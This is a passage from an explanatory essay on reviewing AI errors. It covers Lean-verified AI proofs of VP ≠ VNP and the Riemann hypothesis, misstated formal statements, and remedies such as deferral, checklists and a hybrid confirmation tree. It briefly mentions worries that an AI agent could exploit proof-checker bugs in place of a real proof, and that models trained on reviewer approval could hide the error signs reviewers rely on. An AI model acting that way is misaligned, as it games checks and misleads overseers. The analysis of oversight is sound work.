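Mathematics is the clearest case in which checking makes most of an author's error structure irrelevant. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent.

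That small difference greatly changes how many operations a computer needs. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only polynomially with the grid's size *n*. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) operations, which grows faster than any polynomial. Here Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

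Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the techniques in the two companies' papers look similar. Both proofs also come with versions for the proof assistant Lean, and Aaronson writes that this certifies them well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal article. If the only evidence were that two AI systems had reached the same conclusion, a sceptic could point out that such systems often share errors.

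The three papers that OpenAI withdrew from its October collection of 722 had no Lean versions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof assistant would catch.

As the misstated version of Fermat's last theorem showed, Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For VP ≠ VNP, somebody has to confirm that the formal definitions are right. For example, the definitions must allow a calculation to reuse intermediate results any number of times. If they didn't, Lean could verify a weaker theorem without reporting any problem.

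Xena, a blog about formal mathematics, reports that 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, but in around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary from the paper. Although OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

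Definitions can also be long. Another company, Axiom, announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Around 5,600 lines of code define the terms in its statement, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups. A proof is some evidence that the statement is right, since a garbled statement would often be false and so impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against an error that leaves the statement true but too easy to prove.

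The argument written for human readers may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A valid formal proof still proves its formal statement, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, or reuse part of it, can't assume that Lean has checked it.

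The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how people can deal with these gaps. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after confirming four things:

- The formal statement was correct. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had already vetted it.
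- The code compiled, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent tools.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers protects against errors in Lean itself. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to try. He built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

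Once the code exists, this checking takes little human effort. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes. People had to read only the statement, which experts had already examined, rather than 17 million lines. In the decision rule, *m* is close to zero for invalid steps, and almost all the remaining risk lies in the statement.

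Few other kinds of work allow this. A program can confirm that a cited court case exists, but no formal language can express whether a summary of a patient's history is fair. For work that doesn't allow it, organisations need ways to reduce errors, make them easier to catch or limit the harm they do.

### More human-like errors

Training models to make human-like mistakes, as Schneier and Sanders propose, could help reviewers choose where to look, because they could use what they know about where people tend to go wrong. But it could also make errors harder to recognise on a close reading. A dose of 100 tablets a day is easy to spot because no pharmacist would suggest it, but a model trained to avoid strange errors might write "two tablets" when the patient should take one.

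The proposal also depends on people being good at catching human errors, but the *BMJ*'s referees missed most of the errors planted in human-written papers. No study seems to have compared how well reviewers catch strange errors with how well they catch human-like ones from otherwise similar AI systems.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system that can identify its doubtful cases could pass them to people and handle the rest itself. The benefit depends partly on the confidence signal and partly on people's accuracy on the cases they receive. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and passes on 200 cases that include 80 of those errors. If people decide 95% of the 200 correctly, they make 10 errors. The system still makes 20 errors in the cases it keeps, so the total falls to 30. If the cases are hard for people too and they get only 70% right, they make 60 errors and the total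 is 80.

People also need to know how to correct a system's output. In the image-sorting experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants corrected fewer errors when the marked images were of animals the program had not learned to classify. Yet they rated the workings of that version as easier to understand, and their willingness to rely on the two versions did not differ significantly. A company that measured only users' attitudes would have missed the difference in performance.

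### Error reports and checklists

Developers could publish error rates by type and task as well as overall. The clinic could then see that wrong doses made up half of System B's 2% error rate. The best evidence that this would help is indirect. The workers who benefited from Marvin's simple error pattern learned it from immediate feedback, not from a written report. Vicente and Matute's written warning reduced errors, but it gave only an overall error rate.

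Checklists turn such knowledge into specific questions. The four checks on the Riemann proof work like a checklist for AI-written mathematics, and the first exposes the 38 OpenAI results whose code did not state the main theorem. In clinical notes, AI judges found more omissions when they first listed the facts a note should contain. Neither example shows how much a checklist helps human reviewers of ordinary documents. A checklist also covers only errors someone has anticipated, so reviewers still need some time to read without one.

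### Independent first judgements

People who see an AI system's answer first may follow it too readily or dismiss it too quickly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides between them.

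Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI, and compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

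In some of the datasets, the AI also explained its advice. The tree did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on their own in that task, so a second person's judgement was hardly better than chance.

If all judgements are independent, people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, then

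accuracy of the tree = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *h* at 80% and *a* at 90%, the tree is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than a person or the AI alone.

Real judgements are not independent, however, and cases that misled the AI often misled people too. As a result, when the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second person rejected that answer only 47% of the time. People who received AI advice rejected the wrong answer in 80% of such disagreements. The tree still did better overall because it made more use of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the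 time, while people who received AI advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time.

The tree therefore improves accuracy while leaving more AI errors uncorrected. The AI was right in 77% of cases. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Per 100 cases, that is about eight more correct decisions in the first group and three fewer in the second. Under the decision rule, advice would become the better arrangement only if mistakes made when the AI is wrong were about three times as harmful as other mistakes. This could happen in cancer screening if the AI's errors were mostly missed tumours and people's were mostly false alarms.

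An organisation can improve the results by choosing an accurate second person. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in a tree with a highly accurate second person than with AI advice. These experts judge only the disputed cases. But the procedure needs answers that either match or don't, such as whether to take a biopsy. Two independently written reports will never match, so a manager would have to compare their main conclusions.

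### Measuring a structure that changes

Error structure is harder to measure than error rate. If one kind of error occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a tester who examines 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing none. The tester needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester must then find out how often reviewers miss each kind, usually by planting errors. Records of ordinary use are of limited help because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out, seeing someone follow advice doesn't show whether they would have reached the same answer without it.

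A buyer rarely needs the whole error structure, though. In the clinic's example, wrong doses account for 83% of System A's expected loss and 99% of System B's, so a test that planted only dose errors would have ranked the two systems correctly. But the buyer needs to know in advance which errors would be the most serious, and an unfamiliar system may make serious errors that nobody thought to test for.

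Error structure and error rate can also change when a developer releases a new model. An organisation can measure both again before adopting the new version, but reviewers' habits are harder to update. Someone who has learned that a model often miscounts objects in pictures may keep checking its counts after the developer has fixed the problem, and miss a new weakness in dates. This favours remedies that don't require knowledge of a particular model, such as proof checkers and independent judgements. Where reviewers depend on such knowledge, an organisation may do better to keep a slightly less accurate model that its staff understand than to adopt every new release.

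A more optimistic objection is that reviewers will learn the signs of AI errors, as they have learned those of human errors. Lawyers now know that a chatbot may invent cases, and the sensible response is to look up every citation. This learning lowers *m* and would weaken step 3 of the argument, because reviewers would have cues for AI errors too. It would not weaken step 5, because reviewers would be using error structure to decide what to trust. But reviewers can learn these signs only if they find out about the errors they missed, and if developers train models on the same reviewers' approval, the signs that reviewers have learned to notice may be the first to disappear.
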